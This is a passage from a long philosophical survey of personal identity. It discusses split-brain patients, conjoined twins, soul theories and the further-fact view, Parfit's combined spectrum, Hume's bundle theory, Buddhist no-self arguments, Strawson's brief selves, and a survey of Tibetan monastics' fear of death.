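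Critics such as Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga replied that two minds could produce these results by cueing each other. For example, one hemisphere might make a small movement that the other notices. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side, and deeper parts of the brain still connect the two. In *Split-Brain* (2020), researchers from both camps, including de Haan and Corballis, agreed that the existing evidence couldn't settle whether consciousness was divided.

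*Visual integration across fixation* describes two later experiments by Pinto's group, which found that a patient no longer combined visual information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately. The researchers took this as further support for one conscious mind with divided unconscious processing. That support would be weaker if the patient relied on cues passed through the body, because two minds could combine the information that way too.

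Theories of consciousness can imply different numbers of subjects given the same results. Information integration theory identifies a conscious subject with a system whose parts share information in a sufficiently unified way. In a simplified model in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), cutting the connections replaces one such system with two. On Madden's account, which appeals to what the brain is for, there is still one subject, whose mind isn't working as it should. Madden compares the patient to a football team divided by thick fog down the middle of the pitch. The players can coordinate only with teammates on their own side of the fog, but they are still one team.

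Elizabeth Schechter thinks there are two thinkers, each consisting of the whole animal except for one hemisphere. Madden objects that if surgeons then removed the right hemisphere, the animal would have exactly the same parts as one of these thinkers. Schechter agrees that an animal can think after losing a hemisphere, so the animal and that thinker would be two thinkers in the same place.

### Twins who share a body or a brain

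Abigail and Brittany Hensel are conjoined twins with two heads and, below the neck, what looks like one body. Each has her own brain and controls one arm, so it is hard to deny that there are two people. If there is only one animal, at least one of the twins isn't an animal, and perhaps none of us is. Madden answers that there may be two animals, since each twin has the kind of nervous system that enables an animal to sense and act as a unit. Similarly, two states that abolish the border controls between them are still two states if each keeps its own government.

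Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue links their thalami, which relay sensory information. Their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees or tastes. If these reports are accurate, the twins might share a single experience that belongs to two streams of consciousness, or one stimulus might cause a separate experience in each of them. Telling each other what they taste wouldn't show which of these is happening.

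Neither pair of twins began as one thinking person, so they can't show what happens to a person who divides. A split-brain patient was one thinking person before the operation, but finding two subjects afterward still wouldn't tell us who they were. Suppose both subjects are people and both are continuous with the woman who signed the consent form. The non-branching rule implies that she died in surgery. Lewis's view implies that two people signed the form. An animalist can say that she is the organism in the hospital bed, whose consciousness is now divided.

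## Souls and identity as a further fact

Fission is a problem for any theory on which people persist by keeping something that can divide. A soul that can't divide would avoid this problem, since it could go with Lefty, with Righty or with neither, but not with both. There would then be a true answer about where you went, even if nobody could discover it by examining the two bodies or questioning the two people. Parfit called this kind of truth a further fact, meaning a fact about who is who that physical and psychological continuity don't settle.

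Philosophers can accept that we are souls without accepting that personal identity has no informative criterion, and vice versa. The first claim is about what we are, and the second is about whether anything more basic makes us persist. They are easy to confuse because many people who believe in a further fact about identity also believe in souls.

### Two separable claims

Richard Swinburne (2021), in *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, describes each person on earth as made up of a body and a soul, of which only the soul is essential. He also defends what he calls the simple theory, the view that being the same person doesn't consist in any amount of shared matter, memory or other continuity.

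Trenton Merricks rejects criteria of identity without appealing to souls. Merricks (1998), in *There Are No Criteria of Identity Over Time*, argues that nothing, whether a person, a mountain or a ship, has an informative criterion of persistence. Merricks (2001), in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*, asks how human beings could be immortal if they are physical objects that cease to exist when they die. Rejecting criteria helps here, because nobody can then object that a person's return after a gap would violate the criterion of identity.

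Someone who believes in souls could also give a criterion for their persistence. She might say that each soul has its own immaterial quality, a little like a taste, and persists for as long as something has that quality.

The views of E. J. Lowe and Roderick Chisholm fall between those of Swinburne and Merricks. Lowe thought that nothing more basic explains why a person persists, and that a person is distinct from her body and from every part of it but still has a weight and a location. Chisholm thought that people persist in a strict sense, while bodies do not because they keep exchanging their matter. Balog's *The Illusion of the Enduring Self* lists him among those who believe in a simple, non-material self, though he also took seriously the idea that a person is a tiny physical thing somewhere in the brain.

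### From surgery to souls

Swinburne argues for the soul from the simple theory of personal identity. Any theory that identifies a person by degrees of continuity needs a threshold for how much is enough, and he thinks there is no good reason to choose one threshold over another. Many such theories also allow two later people to qualify as the original person, as in fission.

Swinburne's main example is a woman called Alexandra. A mad surgeon plans to transplant each half of her brain into a different person, replacing the matching half, and then to kill one of the two people. He lets Alexandra choose which. Swinburne thinks there is surely a truth about whether she will survive. William Hasker complained that this is persuasion rather than argument. In *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2021), Swinburne agrees that he only meant to draw attention to how implausible it is to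 deny that there is such a truth.

Swinburne thinks that a full physical and mental description of the person who receives Alexandra's left hemisphere is compatible both with that person being Alexandra and with that person being someone else. He also holds that the same parts, with the same properties and arrangement for the same period, can't make up a different thing. He concludes that if both outcomes are possible, the description must have left out a part, and that part is the soul.

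John Schwenkler replied that perhaps only one of the two is possible, because the physical facts determine who the person is whether or not we can tell. Someone who agrees with Merricks could accept both possibilities but would have to reject Swinburne's principle about parts. On that view, the same purely physical parts could make up Alexandra or somebody else, and nothing about the parts determines which.

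### Surviving the body's destruction

Swinburne has another argument for souls, which he adapted from Descartes and which doesn't involve surgery. He first gave it in the 1980s, so it concerns the year 1984. Swinburne (1996), in *Dualism Intact*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. I am a conscious person, and I exist in 1984.
2. Suppose that something destroys my whole body in the last instant of 1984. Whatever else is true in 1984, as long as it is compatible with this and with my being conscious, it is possible that I still exist in 1985.
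3. It is not possible that I survive the destruction of my body unless I have a soul in 1984.

Suppose that I have no soul in 1984. If that were compatible with my being conscious and then losing my body, premise 2 would imply that I could survive and premise 3 that I couldn't, so it isn't compatible. Losing my body at midnight can hardly have given me a soul earlier in the year, so being conscious must have been enough to guarantee that I had one.

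Premise 3 depends on the principle that a thing can't continue to exist unless some of its stuff does. An oak can replace all its atoms gradually over the years, but sudden destruction leaves no time for gradual replacement. Paul Moser and Arnold vander Nat object that a person might persist through relations such as memory instead. She could then exist in 1985 as an immaterial being without having had any immaterial part in 1984. Swinburne replies that theories of this kind either allow two later people to be the same earlier person or make who you are depend on what happens to somebody else.

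Most critics have attacked premise 2. Alston and Smythe (1994), in *Swinburne's Argument for Dualism*, suggest that I might be purely material in 1984. If a purely material thing can be conscious, premise 2 is false, because no such thing could survive the destruction of all its matter. Swinburne answers that a conscious person can't be purely material. But that is what he set out to prove, so a reader with no opinion about it needs some other reason to accept the premise. He concedes that the argument won't persuade anyone who is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true, and adds that no argument could persuade such a person.

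Alston and Smythe also compare being only a body with being a bachelor. Nobody can be a married bachelor, but a bachelor could have married, and this doesn't show that he isn't a bachelor. Swinburne replies that what a thing consists of is more fundamental to it than marital status is to a person. He borrows an example from Kripke, who thought that a wooden lectern couldn't have been made of ice from the Thames. On his view, if I consist only of matter, I couldn't exist without it, so if I *could* exist without it, I don't consist only of matter.

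This reply is good, but it makes the argument depend entirely on whether I really could exist without my body. Swinburne's evidence is that we can describe, with no apparent contradiction, someone's experiences continuing for a second after their body is destroyed. This raises the same doubt as the zombie argument, since what seems free of contradiction may still be impossible.

Swinburne's answer depends on the claim that each of us knows what it is to be "I" and can work out from this what we could survive. By contrast, you can understand the phrase "the car outside the window" without knowing what makes that car the one it is. His *Response* quotes Howard Robinson's objection that knowing which thing you are referring to doesn't seem to be the same as grasping its intrinsic nature. The objection seems right. A woman who wakes up numb in a dark room can think about herself without knowing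 whether she still has legs, and it is hard to see how she could learn from that thought whether she could exist without a brain.

### Andrea's two futures

Nida-Rümelin (2008) points out in *Transtemporale Identität bewusstseinsfähiger Wesen* that saying Antonello was livelier ten years ago assumes he is the same experiencing individual now. In 2010 she used fission to argue that such individuals can't be bodies. Her conclusion, subject-body dualism, is that a subject isn't a body, isn't even partly made of one, and isn't made of immaterial stuff either. Unlike Swinburne, she doesn't claim that a subject could exist without a body.

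Ludwig (2013), in *The Argument for Subject-Body Dualism from Transtemporal Identity*, sets out Nida-Rümelin's argument. Andrea is about to divide into L-Andrea and R-Andrea, who will have equally good physical and psychological links to her. She wonders which of them she will be, if either. She seems to understand the difference perfectly well: if she is L-Andrea, she will see the left-hand person's face in the mirror, and it will hurt *her* when someone pinches that person's arm. If there is a factual difference between being one and being the other, it can't consist in the links, since they are the same on both sides. Andrea then can't be anything whose persistence depends on such links, which rules out her body, a functional system and anything that a body constitutes. Nida-Rümelin thinks the only alternative is that all our thinking about our own futures involves an illusion, which she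 considers untenable.

She supports this with an observation about changing one's mind. Suppose you believe that you would survive if a machine scanned and destroyed your brain and built a new one, and you expect to have a headache afterwards. Then you give up the psychological theory and decide that you won't have the headache, because you will be dead. You now reject the same thought that you accepted before, "I will have a headache", so your understanding of it never depended on any theory of what makes you persist. Thoughts about unconscious things seem different. When a single cell divides into two, few people feel there is a hidden truth about which of them is the old cell.

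Ludwig asks what "a factual difference" means here. If it means that Andrea really will be one of the two, the argument assumes too much, because she may not survive. If it means only that the two claims differ in content, a materialist can agree. "L-Andrea has Andrea's old body" and "R-Andrea has Andrea's old body" also differ in content, and both could be false. It can't mean that both outcomes are genuinely possible either. If Andrea is L-Andrea, she couldn't have been anybody else, so at most one of the outcomes is possible. The remaining reading is that Andrea doesn't *know* who she will be, which is compatible with her being a material thing.

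Nida-Rümelin replied that she had instead meant that some objective feature would have to be added to all the physical and psychological facts to make Andrea L-Andrea, and a different one to make her R-Andrea. Ludwig, in *Fission, First Person Thought, and Subject-body Dualism*, answers that a materialist can accept this too. The missing feature could be that L-Andrea is Andrea's closest successor, which would make L-Andrea the same person as Andrea if she and R-Andrea weren't tied. He thinks the argument relies on the idea that first-person thought gives us a positive conception of ourselves that excludes every such criterion. In his view, "I" refers to each of us directly, without describing us. This would explain why your thought about the headache stays the same when your theory changes, and it leaves open what sort of thing has the headache.

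### No criterion and no soul

Merricks suggests that many people assume there must be a criterion of persistence because they confuse such a criterion with evidence of persistence. He recognises his small daughter by her looks, voice and habits, but an exact duplicate left by aliens would have all of these, and his daughter could survive changes in any of them.

Merricks also thinks that the burden of proof is on his opponents. They claim that of two different facts, such as a person's persisting and her having a certain kind of continuity with someone later, neither can hold without the other. We can see that this is true of some pairs of facts, such as a figure's having three straight sides and its having three angles. But nobody should believe, without a reason, that the Pacific must be larger than the Atlantic if and only if Columbus sails to America. Merricks sees no better reason to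 believe that persistence necessarily goes with any particular kind of continuity.

This doesn't mean that you could be an inanimate object tomorrow, since you may be essentially a person. Your survival can also still be explained by ordinary facts, such as that you had enough oxygen and didn't step in front of a train.

The view has strange consequences. Langford (2017), in *A Defence of Anti-Criterialism*, accepts that a cat called Tibbles could lose a hair and cease to exist, while another cat took her place, grew a new hair and digested the mouse in her stomach. Duncan finds it absurd that this could happen to Sam, a normal man whose body, memories and stream of consciousness all continue without a break. Langford answers that Duncan hasn't found a contradiction in the idea. Perhaps a law of nature ensures that people with such continuity persist, so that such replacements never happen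 in our world, though they could in a world with other laws.

Langford is right that there is no contradiction, but Merricks's view fits badly with physicalism. People may be physical objects on this view, but the physical facts don't determine how long they last. Two worlds could therefore be physically alike in every detail even though one contained Sam for eighty years and the other contained a series of short-lived people in his place. That is impossible if everything, including minds, supervenes on the physical.

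Xie (2023), in *Brutal Personal Identity*, accepts this openly. Xie holds that whether something is a person is a basic fact, as fundamental as any physical or mental fact, and that personal identity depends on it. Xie considers this simpler than believing in souls. A physicalist will probably find basic facts about personhood no easier to accept than souls.

### Swapped souls

If you are a soul, another soul could replace you without anyone noticing. Locke imagined a man who has Socrates' soul but none of Socrates' memories. Kant described the opposite case in a note to his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He imagined a row of thinking substances, each passing its whole state of mind, including its memories, to the next, as an elastic ball can pass all of its motion to another ball it strikes in a straight line. The last substance would remember everything that had happened to the others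 as if it had happened to itself, even though it was a different substance from them.

For all you can tell from your own experience, this could happen to you every night, or a thousand times while you read this page. The example shows that your memories give you no direct evidence of having had only one soul, though it doesn't show that we aren't souls. It also makes it harder to see why the soul should matter to you. If a new soul took over your memories and plans tonight, neither your family nor the person who woke up in your bed would notice a difference tomorrow.

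Duncan has used a similar worry against everyone who denies that there is a criterion, whether or not they believe in souls. He argues that if all the usual continuity could hold without identity, we wouldn't know that we persist, but we do know it. Xie replies that knowledge doesn't require ruling out every possibility. Continuity is good evidence, though not proof, and being replaced in spite of it would be extremely bad luck. But that assumes such replacements are rare. Langford's law of nature would make them rare, but the world would look the same to us without it, so it is hard to say what evidence we have for the law. The best defence may be that believing in constant replacement would complicate our picture of the world for no gain.

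Soul theories also raise the question of what makes a soul tomorrow the same soul as one today. If the answer is a quality, like a taste, two souls could presumably share it, and the problem of duplicates returns. Swinburne offers two other answers. A soul might consist of immaterial stuff that comes in indivisible units, in which case it is the same soul as long as it is the same unit. Or each soul might have an individual essence, a property such as *being Socrates* that nothing else could have, though he admits that these are "very strange properties indeed".

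Neither answer explains how one soul differs from another exactly like it, and Swinburne thinks nothing could. He suggests that a law of nature may ensure that every human foetus gives rise to a soul, but that no law could ensure that a particular foetus gives rise to yours. A defender of souls can fairly reply that everyone's explanations end somewhere. Someone who says you persist by keeping your brain cells may have no further account of what makes a particle in one of them the same particle over time. Still, people often turn to the soul to learn what makes them persist, and the only answer seems to be that the soul makes them persist.

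### Turning into Greta Garbo

Parfit's combined spectrum is a series of possible operations. In each one, surgeons replace some proportion of the cells in your brain and body with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty. At the near end they replace almost nothing, and you wake up as yourself. At the far end they destroy your whole body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter, and nobody thinks you survive. The operations in between produce people with some of your memories and some of hers, and faces somewhere between the two. Each operation differs from the next by only a few cells.

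Parfit thinks that in some of the middle cases there is no answer to whether the resulting person is you. Someone who believes in an all-or-nothing further fact must instead accept that there is a border somewhere in the series, where a few more cells make the difference between your waking up and your death. Nobody could ever find this border, because the people on either side of it would look, talk and remember almost exactly alike, and would be equally sure or unsure of being you.

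*The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001) defends accepting such a border. It compares the hidden fact to the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis, but it may still be true or false. The comparison will help only those who already think the hypothesis has a truth value. Even for them, it shows only that a truth can be unknowable, and doesn't explain how a few cells could matter so much, which is the more surprising part of the view.

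Swinburne's kind of dualist can explain how a sharp border could exist without being arbitrary. If you were simply a certain amount of your brain, a border at 43 per cent would be an arbitrary line in the definition of a person. A dualist can say instead that it is the point at which the brain could no longer stay connected to your soul. Nobody could observe that connection break, but causes often have sudden effects, as when one more kilogram breaks a rope.

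It is also hard to accept that there is no border. Suppose that the surgeons will torture the person who wakes up from a middle operation, and you want to know whether you will feel it. Williams observed in his paper about torture that it is hard to know what to expect if there is no answer. Being told that the victim will be partly you doesn't help. Swinburne thinks it makes no sense to say that someone is 85 per cent the same person. Parfit admitted that his view is hard to believe, but it needs no hidden facts. People who prefer the border must trust their feeling that there is an answer more than they doubt that a life-or-death difference could leave no trace.

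### What dualism adds

For substance dualists, the further fact about identity is a fact about the soul. Because the soul is something additional to the brain, it can go with one half of a divided brain, stay behind or cease to exist. It can also persist through dreamless sleep if it needs only the capacity for thought. Robinson notes that Swinburne corrects Descartes on this point, because we sometimes exist without thinking.

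Souls raise problems of their own. Olson asks why a blow to the head or a general anaesthetic should stop a soul from thinking, if it shares no parts with the brain. Swinburne answers that during our lives the body keeps the soul in existence, along with its beliefs and desires, so we should expect the soul to depend on the brain. This is consistent, but it leaves very little that we could observe the soul doing and the brain not doing. Jeremy Skrzypek raised the problem of too many thinkers, since you and your soul both seem to be thinking your thoughts. Swinburne replies that there is one event of thinking, and that "my soul" is only a more precise description than "me" of what does it.

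Property dualists add facts about experience to the physical facts, but they don't add a further thing that has the experiences. In the fission case, they can say what it is like to be Lefty and what it is like to be Righty, and that no physical description captures either, but they can't work out from this which of the two is you. Balog points out that a property dualist can therefore agree with Parfit that a self is nothing more than connected experiences.

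Nida-Rümelin would object that only a simple subject could unite the experiences someone has at one moment. Balog compares this to saying that pins are united because they are stuck in the same cushion. The experiences would still have to be co-conscious, and if they are, a simple subject isn't needed to unite them.

There may also be a connection in the other direction. Ludwig argues that if a subject of experience could survive fission as one of the two successors, then mental properties can't be reducible to physical or functional ones, since no physical or functional difference would favour either successor. Believing that such survival is possible would then be a reason to accept property dualism, but not to believe in souls, because Andrea herself might still be a material thing.

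## Momentary selves and the denial of a lasting self

If a self is nothing more than connected experiences, perhaps there was never a lasting self whose persistence needed explaining. David Hume looked for a self and found only perceptions. Galen Strawson believes in selves, but thinks each one lasts a few seconds at most. Daniel Dennett thinks a self is a useful fiction. All three would deny that one inner self lasts from childhood to old age, but they disagree about what to say instead. For example, Strawson's brief selves are real and can be in pain, whereas a fictional self can't be in pain any more than Sherlock Holmes can. None of the three has to deny that a human organism can live for decades.

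### Hume's bundle

Hume's argument in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), depends on his view that every real idea comes from an impression, such as a sensation or a passion. The idea of a lasting self would have to come from an impression that stays the same throughout life. We have no such impression, because pains, pleasures and passions come and go. When Hume looked into himself, he always found some perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred: "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception." He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions that follow one another very quickly. He also said that he could truly be said not to exist during sound sleep, when his perceptions stopped.

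Hume thought we believe in a lasting self because the mind moves easily along a series of related things and mistakes the series for one thing. If a brick church falls down and the parish rebuilds it in stone to a modern design, people call it the same church, though its form and material have both changed. He compared a mind to a republic that continues while its members and laws change. A mind's perceptions are linked because earlier ones cause later ones, and this causal chain extends further than memory does, so Reid's forgetful general would be no problem for this view. Hume pointed out that hardly anyone could say what he was thinking on 11 March 1719, but nobody concludes that he was someone else that day.

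Hume may have looked for the self in the wrong place. Madden draws on G. E. Moore's distinction between what I see and my seeing of it. The taste of coffee and the sound of an engine are things I am aware of, and finding no self among them doesn't show that my awareness has no subject. If an experience is a relation between a subject and an object, an experience without a subject is as impossible as a collision involving only one thing. A defender of Hume can deny that experience is a relation and compare it to lightning, as Georg Lichtenberg did. Lightning needs the right atmospheric conditions, but no object does the flashing. Similarly, an experience might need a working brain without belonging to anything.

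We could still exist even if experiences don't belong to a subject in this way. Madden points out that "I" could refer to the whole bundle of experiences in which the thought occurs. Hume's theory can therefore be read either as an account of what a self is or as a denial that selves exist.

Hume became dissatisfied with his own account of the self. In an *Appendix* to the *Treatise*, he wrote that he was lost in a "labyrinth". He couldn't give up either of two principles: that all our distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives a real connection between distinct existences. The two don't contradict each other, so scholars still argue about what troubled him. *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* interprets him as worrying that association links perceptions too weakly to justify his picture of the mind as a single system of causes and effects.

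Hume's theory doesn't explain what makes a perception yours. He says you believe in a self because your thought passes easily from one of your perceptions to the next. But it never passes along your neighbour's perceptions, and something has to make certain perceptions yours before you can survey them. Hume saw that the difficulty would disappear if perceptions belonged to something simple, or if we could perceive real connections between them. A modern bundle theorist can reply that the causal connections are real whether or not anyone perceives them.

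### The monk and the chariot

Buddhist philosophers developed a causal theory of this kind many centuries earlier. In the *Questions of Milinda*, a dialogue from around the first century, King Milinda asks a monk his name. The monk replies that people call him Nāgasena, but that this is "a mere name" and implies no individual (translation from Ancient Buddhist Texts, *There is no Permanent Individuality*).

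Buddhists traditionally analyse a person into five aggregates: the body, feelings, perceptions, dispositions and consciousness. In the version in Oklahoma State University's *Metaphysics*, the king asks whether Nāgasena is any of these, or all of them combined, or something else. Nāgasena answers no each time, and the king accuses him of lying. Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there. The king came by chariot, but he has to admit that the chariot isn't the axle, the wheels or any other part, nor all the parts together, nor anything else. "Chariot" is just what we say when the parts are joined in a certain way, and "Nāgasena" is a word of the same kind.

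You could accept all this and still believe in chariots, if a chariot just is the parts joined in that way. Nāgasena's questions count against a separate owner of the parts, which is what many of his contemporaries thought a self was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy*, Indian philosophers hardly ever used "self" and "person" as synonyms. The self, or *ātman*, was a human being's essence, while the person was the whole complex of body, mind and senses. Buddhists could deny the self and still speak of persons as a convenient way of talking.

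Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth to fifth century, gave a more systematic argument. He thought we should believe in a thing only if we can perceive it or have good reason to infer it. We can't perceive the power of sight, for example, but we can infer it because a sighted person sees a pot that a blind person in the same light doesn't. He thought nothing similar requires us to infer a self. This raises the question of what "I" refers to, as Das explains in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*. Vasubandhu's answer was that it refers to the changing aggregates, which we mistake for a self.

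These aggregates last only a moment, so the person has to be a causal series of them. Vasubandhu compared this to a fruit, which comes from a seed by way of the sprout, the stem and the flower, though nothing has to stay the same throughout. An action can likewise have consequences years later through a series of momentary states. The *Questions of Milinda* applies the idea to blame. A thief pleads that the mangoes he took weren't the ones the owner planted, but he is still guilty because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones.

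### The objection from memory

Philosophers of the Nyāya school, who believed in a lasting self, argued that such a series couldn't explain recognition. Suppose you see a mango, pick it up and think, "I am touching what I saw." Neither sense could have perceived the mango in both ways, so a single thing must have both seen and touched it. Similarly, if you want a mango because you remember enjoying one last year, you must be the person who enjoyed it, since someone else's memory wouldn't make you want one.

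Vasubandhu answered that a memory arises from a state of mind that an earlier perception helped to cause. Devadatta can't remember what Yajñadatta saw because Yajñadatta's perceptions and Devadatta's thoughts belong to different causal series, which can be distinct without lasting owners.

But causal connections also hold between people. Nyāya critics gave the example of a teacher, whose thoughts cause thoughts in a pupil, though the pupil doesn't remember the teacher's childhood. This resembles Gustafsson's example of the philosopher and her reader, and the Buddhist has to answer it in much the same way, by saying which kinds of cause hold a series together. Buddhists who believe in rebirth can't appeal to the body, because they need a series that can leave one body for another. The debate went on for centuries. *Udayana's Concept of the Self and Arguments for its Existence and Persistence*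 examines Udayana, a later Nyāya thinker who wrote a treatise on the subject.

I think the Nyāya argument is stronger about a single moment than about a lifetime. Jane's quasi-memory of Venice shows how someone could seem to remember seeing something another person saw. But it is harder to see how the thought "I am touching what I saw" could be divided among several thinkers, none of whom has the whole of it. That suggests each thought has a single subject, without showing that the same subject lasts a whole life.

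### Selves that last three seconds

Strawson holds almost exactly this view. He thinks that an experience must be *for* someone or something, and that denying this would be crazy. In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience...*, he distinguishes three uses of the word "subject". A thick subject is a whole human being. A traditional subject is an inner self that still exists during dreamless sleep. A thin subject exists only while it is having an experience.

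A thin subject needn't be brief. In *Metaphysics*, part of his 2009 book *Selves*, Strawson counts Descartes as a believer in thin subjects, because Descartes thought that a mind consists entirely of its thinking and so can never stop thinking. Such a mind could be immortal. Strawson concludes that human selves are brief because he also claims that our experience comes in short unbroken periods, each with its own subject that ends when the period does. He bets that none lasts longer than about three seconds.

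One period might follow another without a gap, or even begin before the last has finished, as one group of neurons takes over from another. For a moment there would be two subjects in your head, neither aware of the other. This gives Strawson an answer to Duncan, who argued that you last as long as your stream of consciousness does. Two experiences can overlap in time without sharing a part, so they needn't share a subject either. Strawson doesn't face the bridge problem, because on his view no self has to last through the night.

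Strawson calls these thin subjects selves because he thinks a self has to be a single mental thing. The brain system behind a person's mental life lasts much longer, but he doubts that it is unified enough to count as one thing. A subject that hears music and tastes wine at the same moment seems to him as good an example of unity as there is. He doesn't think its short life counts against it, because some particles that physicists treat as fundamental exist for far less than three seconds.

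William James, whom Strawson often cites, had proposed something similar in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he held that the passing thought is itself the thinker. Each thought inherits what the previous thought counted as its own, as one herdsman might inherit a herd from another, and passes it on to the next. Kant had used his row of elastic balls to warn that we might be a series of different substances without knowing it. James thought that thoughts do hand on their contents in this way, and that we need no soul to explain why a life feels continuous.

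Strawson says his own life doesn't feel continuous in this way. He remembers falling out of a punt, and remembers it from the inside, but has no sense that the self he is now was there. Shoemaker, in a review of *Selves*, finds this hard to believe. Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, can't understand what it would be like to live that way.

Shoemaker also objects to the argument, pointing out that a man can't be a husband without a spouse, but he existed before the wedding. In the same way, perhaps nobody counts as a thin subject while asleep, but the person who was one at bedtime still exists. Strawson anticipated this objection in his book, where an imaginary critic makes fun of the "thin eater", who exists only while eating. Strawson replies that he still has to show why thin subjects are more important than thin eaters. Shoemaker answers that importance is beside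 the point, because a thin subject may still be only a phase in the life of something that lasts longer. This seems right, since the definition of a thin subject can't establish on its own that there are brief selves. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing longer-lived has enough unity, and an animalist will say that a living organism does.

Nagel thinks Strawson has actually given us a reason to say that there is no self apart from the human being. Most of us are convinced that whoever is hearing an oboe now also had the experiences we remember, but a thin subject did not have them. Nor does it know algebra or how to make an omelette, since Strawson attributes such knowledge to the human being and its brain. Nagel offers no better theory of the self, and accepts that Strawson's arguments help show why one is so hard to find.

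### Stories and models

Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity. We can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when the chair will tip over, but it isn't an atom or any other part of the chair. People tell stories about themselves, and Dennett calls the self a "centre of narrative gravity", the character around whom these stories are organised. As with other fictional characters, some questions about the self have no answer because the story doesn't settle them, and whether the hero of the last chapter is the hero of the first may be one of these.

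Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has ever been or had a self. Instead, some organisms' brains construct models of the whole organism. We look through such a model without noticing it, as we would a clean window, so we seem to be directly aware of a self.

Madden explains how a model could guide an organism without being about anything real. Suppose an army tricks children into steering a missile by giving them a computer game in which they fly a cartoon bird back to its nest. A child's thoughts about the bird control the missile, but they don't seem to be about the missile, and there is no bird. Perhaps our thoughts about ourselves control an organism in much the same way.

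But something must have the model. Madden thinks our thoughts about ourselves can be about this thing even if they describe it badly. A man who believes his mother is kinder and wiser than any human could be is still thinking about his mother. Likewise, if you think of yourself as an unchanging presence behind your eyes, you may be an organism with a mistaken view of itself.

Metzinger can agree that an organism has a self-model and still refuse to call the organism a self. His disagreement with an animalist would then be partly about the word "self". The animalist could accept everything Metzinger says about the brain and still ask what it takes for that organism to persist.

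### Climbing Everest without a climber

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit claimed that we could describe reality completely without saying that people exist, though he didn't deny that they do. Quassim Cassam objected that we can't fully describe thoughts about ourselves without saying whom they are about. Because of this objection, Parfit (1999) withdrew the claim in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*. He added that having to mention people doesn't make them anything extra. We can't fully describe the thought "That is my audio system" without mentioning the audio system, and nobody thinks that an audio system is more than its connected components.

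Parfit instead defended the weaker claim that beings could lack the concept of a person, or of any other subject of experience, and understand reality no worse than we do. The beings he imagined are much like us and have the concept of a body. They give names to sequences of thoughts, experiences and acts. Where we say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest. Instead of "I am angry," they say "Anger has arisen here." A mountaineer among them might think, "Should this include a crossing of that ridge of ice?"

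P. F. Strawson, following Kant, argued that we can know an objective world only if we can ascribe our observations to ourselves, because otherwise we couldn't fit them together into one picture. Parfit replies that his imagined beings could fit their observations together by knowing that the ones they remember were all made along the path of one body, without having to think of them as *theirs*.

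Parfit accepts that these beings would be subjects, so he hasn't shown that there could be experiences without a subject. He wanted to answer a version of Butler's circularity objection. John McDowell had suggested that we can't understand a flow of experience without already having the idea of a person who has it. If Parfit's imagined beings make sense, we could teach them what a person is by starting from sequences of experience they already understand.

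Parfit says that some of these beings could be physicalists and others dualists. The denial of a lasting self is also hard to tie to one theory of consciousness. Dennett and Metzinger are physicalists, and in ancient India the Cārvāka materialists, like the Buddhists, denied that people have an inner essence. Strawson calls himself a materialist but is attracted to panpsychism. Vasubandhu also wrote for the Yogācāra school, which scholars often read as idealist and which added a "store-consciousness" to keep the causal series going. All these thinkers could agree that nothing inside a person stays the same for a lifetime, because that claim concerns how experiences are connected, not what an experience is.

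### Monks who fear death

Buddhist philosophers and Parfit thought giving up belief in a lasting self should make death less frightening. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this by giving questionnaires to Tibetan Buddhists living in monasteries in India. They compared the answers with those of lay Tibetans, Buddhists from Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of whom were Christian or not religious.

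The researchers asked 520 people how much their personality and values would stay the same over a week, a year and five years, and whether they had an essential core that never changes. Nearly 1,600 people filled in a 31-item questionnaire about dying within a year, including four questions about the destruction of the self. The table gives the average answers.

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) |
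|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) |

The monastics denied a lasting self much more firmly than anyone else, and 95 per cent of them said this belief helped them cope with death. Yet they were by far the most afraid of annihilation. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars, asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, gave an average of 2.23.

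In another task, participants chose between keeping a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months of life and giving it to a stranger, who would gain some other amount. About 72 per cent of the monastics said they would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years. In the other groups, between 26 and 34 per cent said the same. The researchers didn't give this task to lay Buddhists.

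On the whole questionnaire, the monastics were no more afraid of death than most of the other groups, so these results don't show that they feared it more in general. One of the four questions on which they differed was whether they feared death because of "the loss and destruction of the self", an odd question for someone who thinks there is no self to lose. The choice about the medicine was hypothetical, and some monastics may have thought that their own lives would do more good than a stranger's. Denying a core self also doesn't always go with greater fear, since the lay Buddhists mostly denied it too and were about as afraid as the Americans. Monastic life may itself make death more vivid. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhists, found that they fear death because they understand it so well, and use this fear in their practice.

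Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believed the doctrine but still felt that they had lived their own pasts. Anyone who remembers a first kiss seems to remember it as their own, whatever they believe about selves. In a famous Tibetan autobiography, the holy man Milarepa describes finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags, and he writes about the grief as his own. Buddhists distinguish a philosophical belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an instinctive one, which only long meditation can remove. The study included no long-term meditators, so it didn't test whether losing the instinctive belief reduces fear of death.

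## Panpsychism and the combination of small subjects

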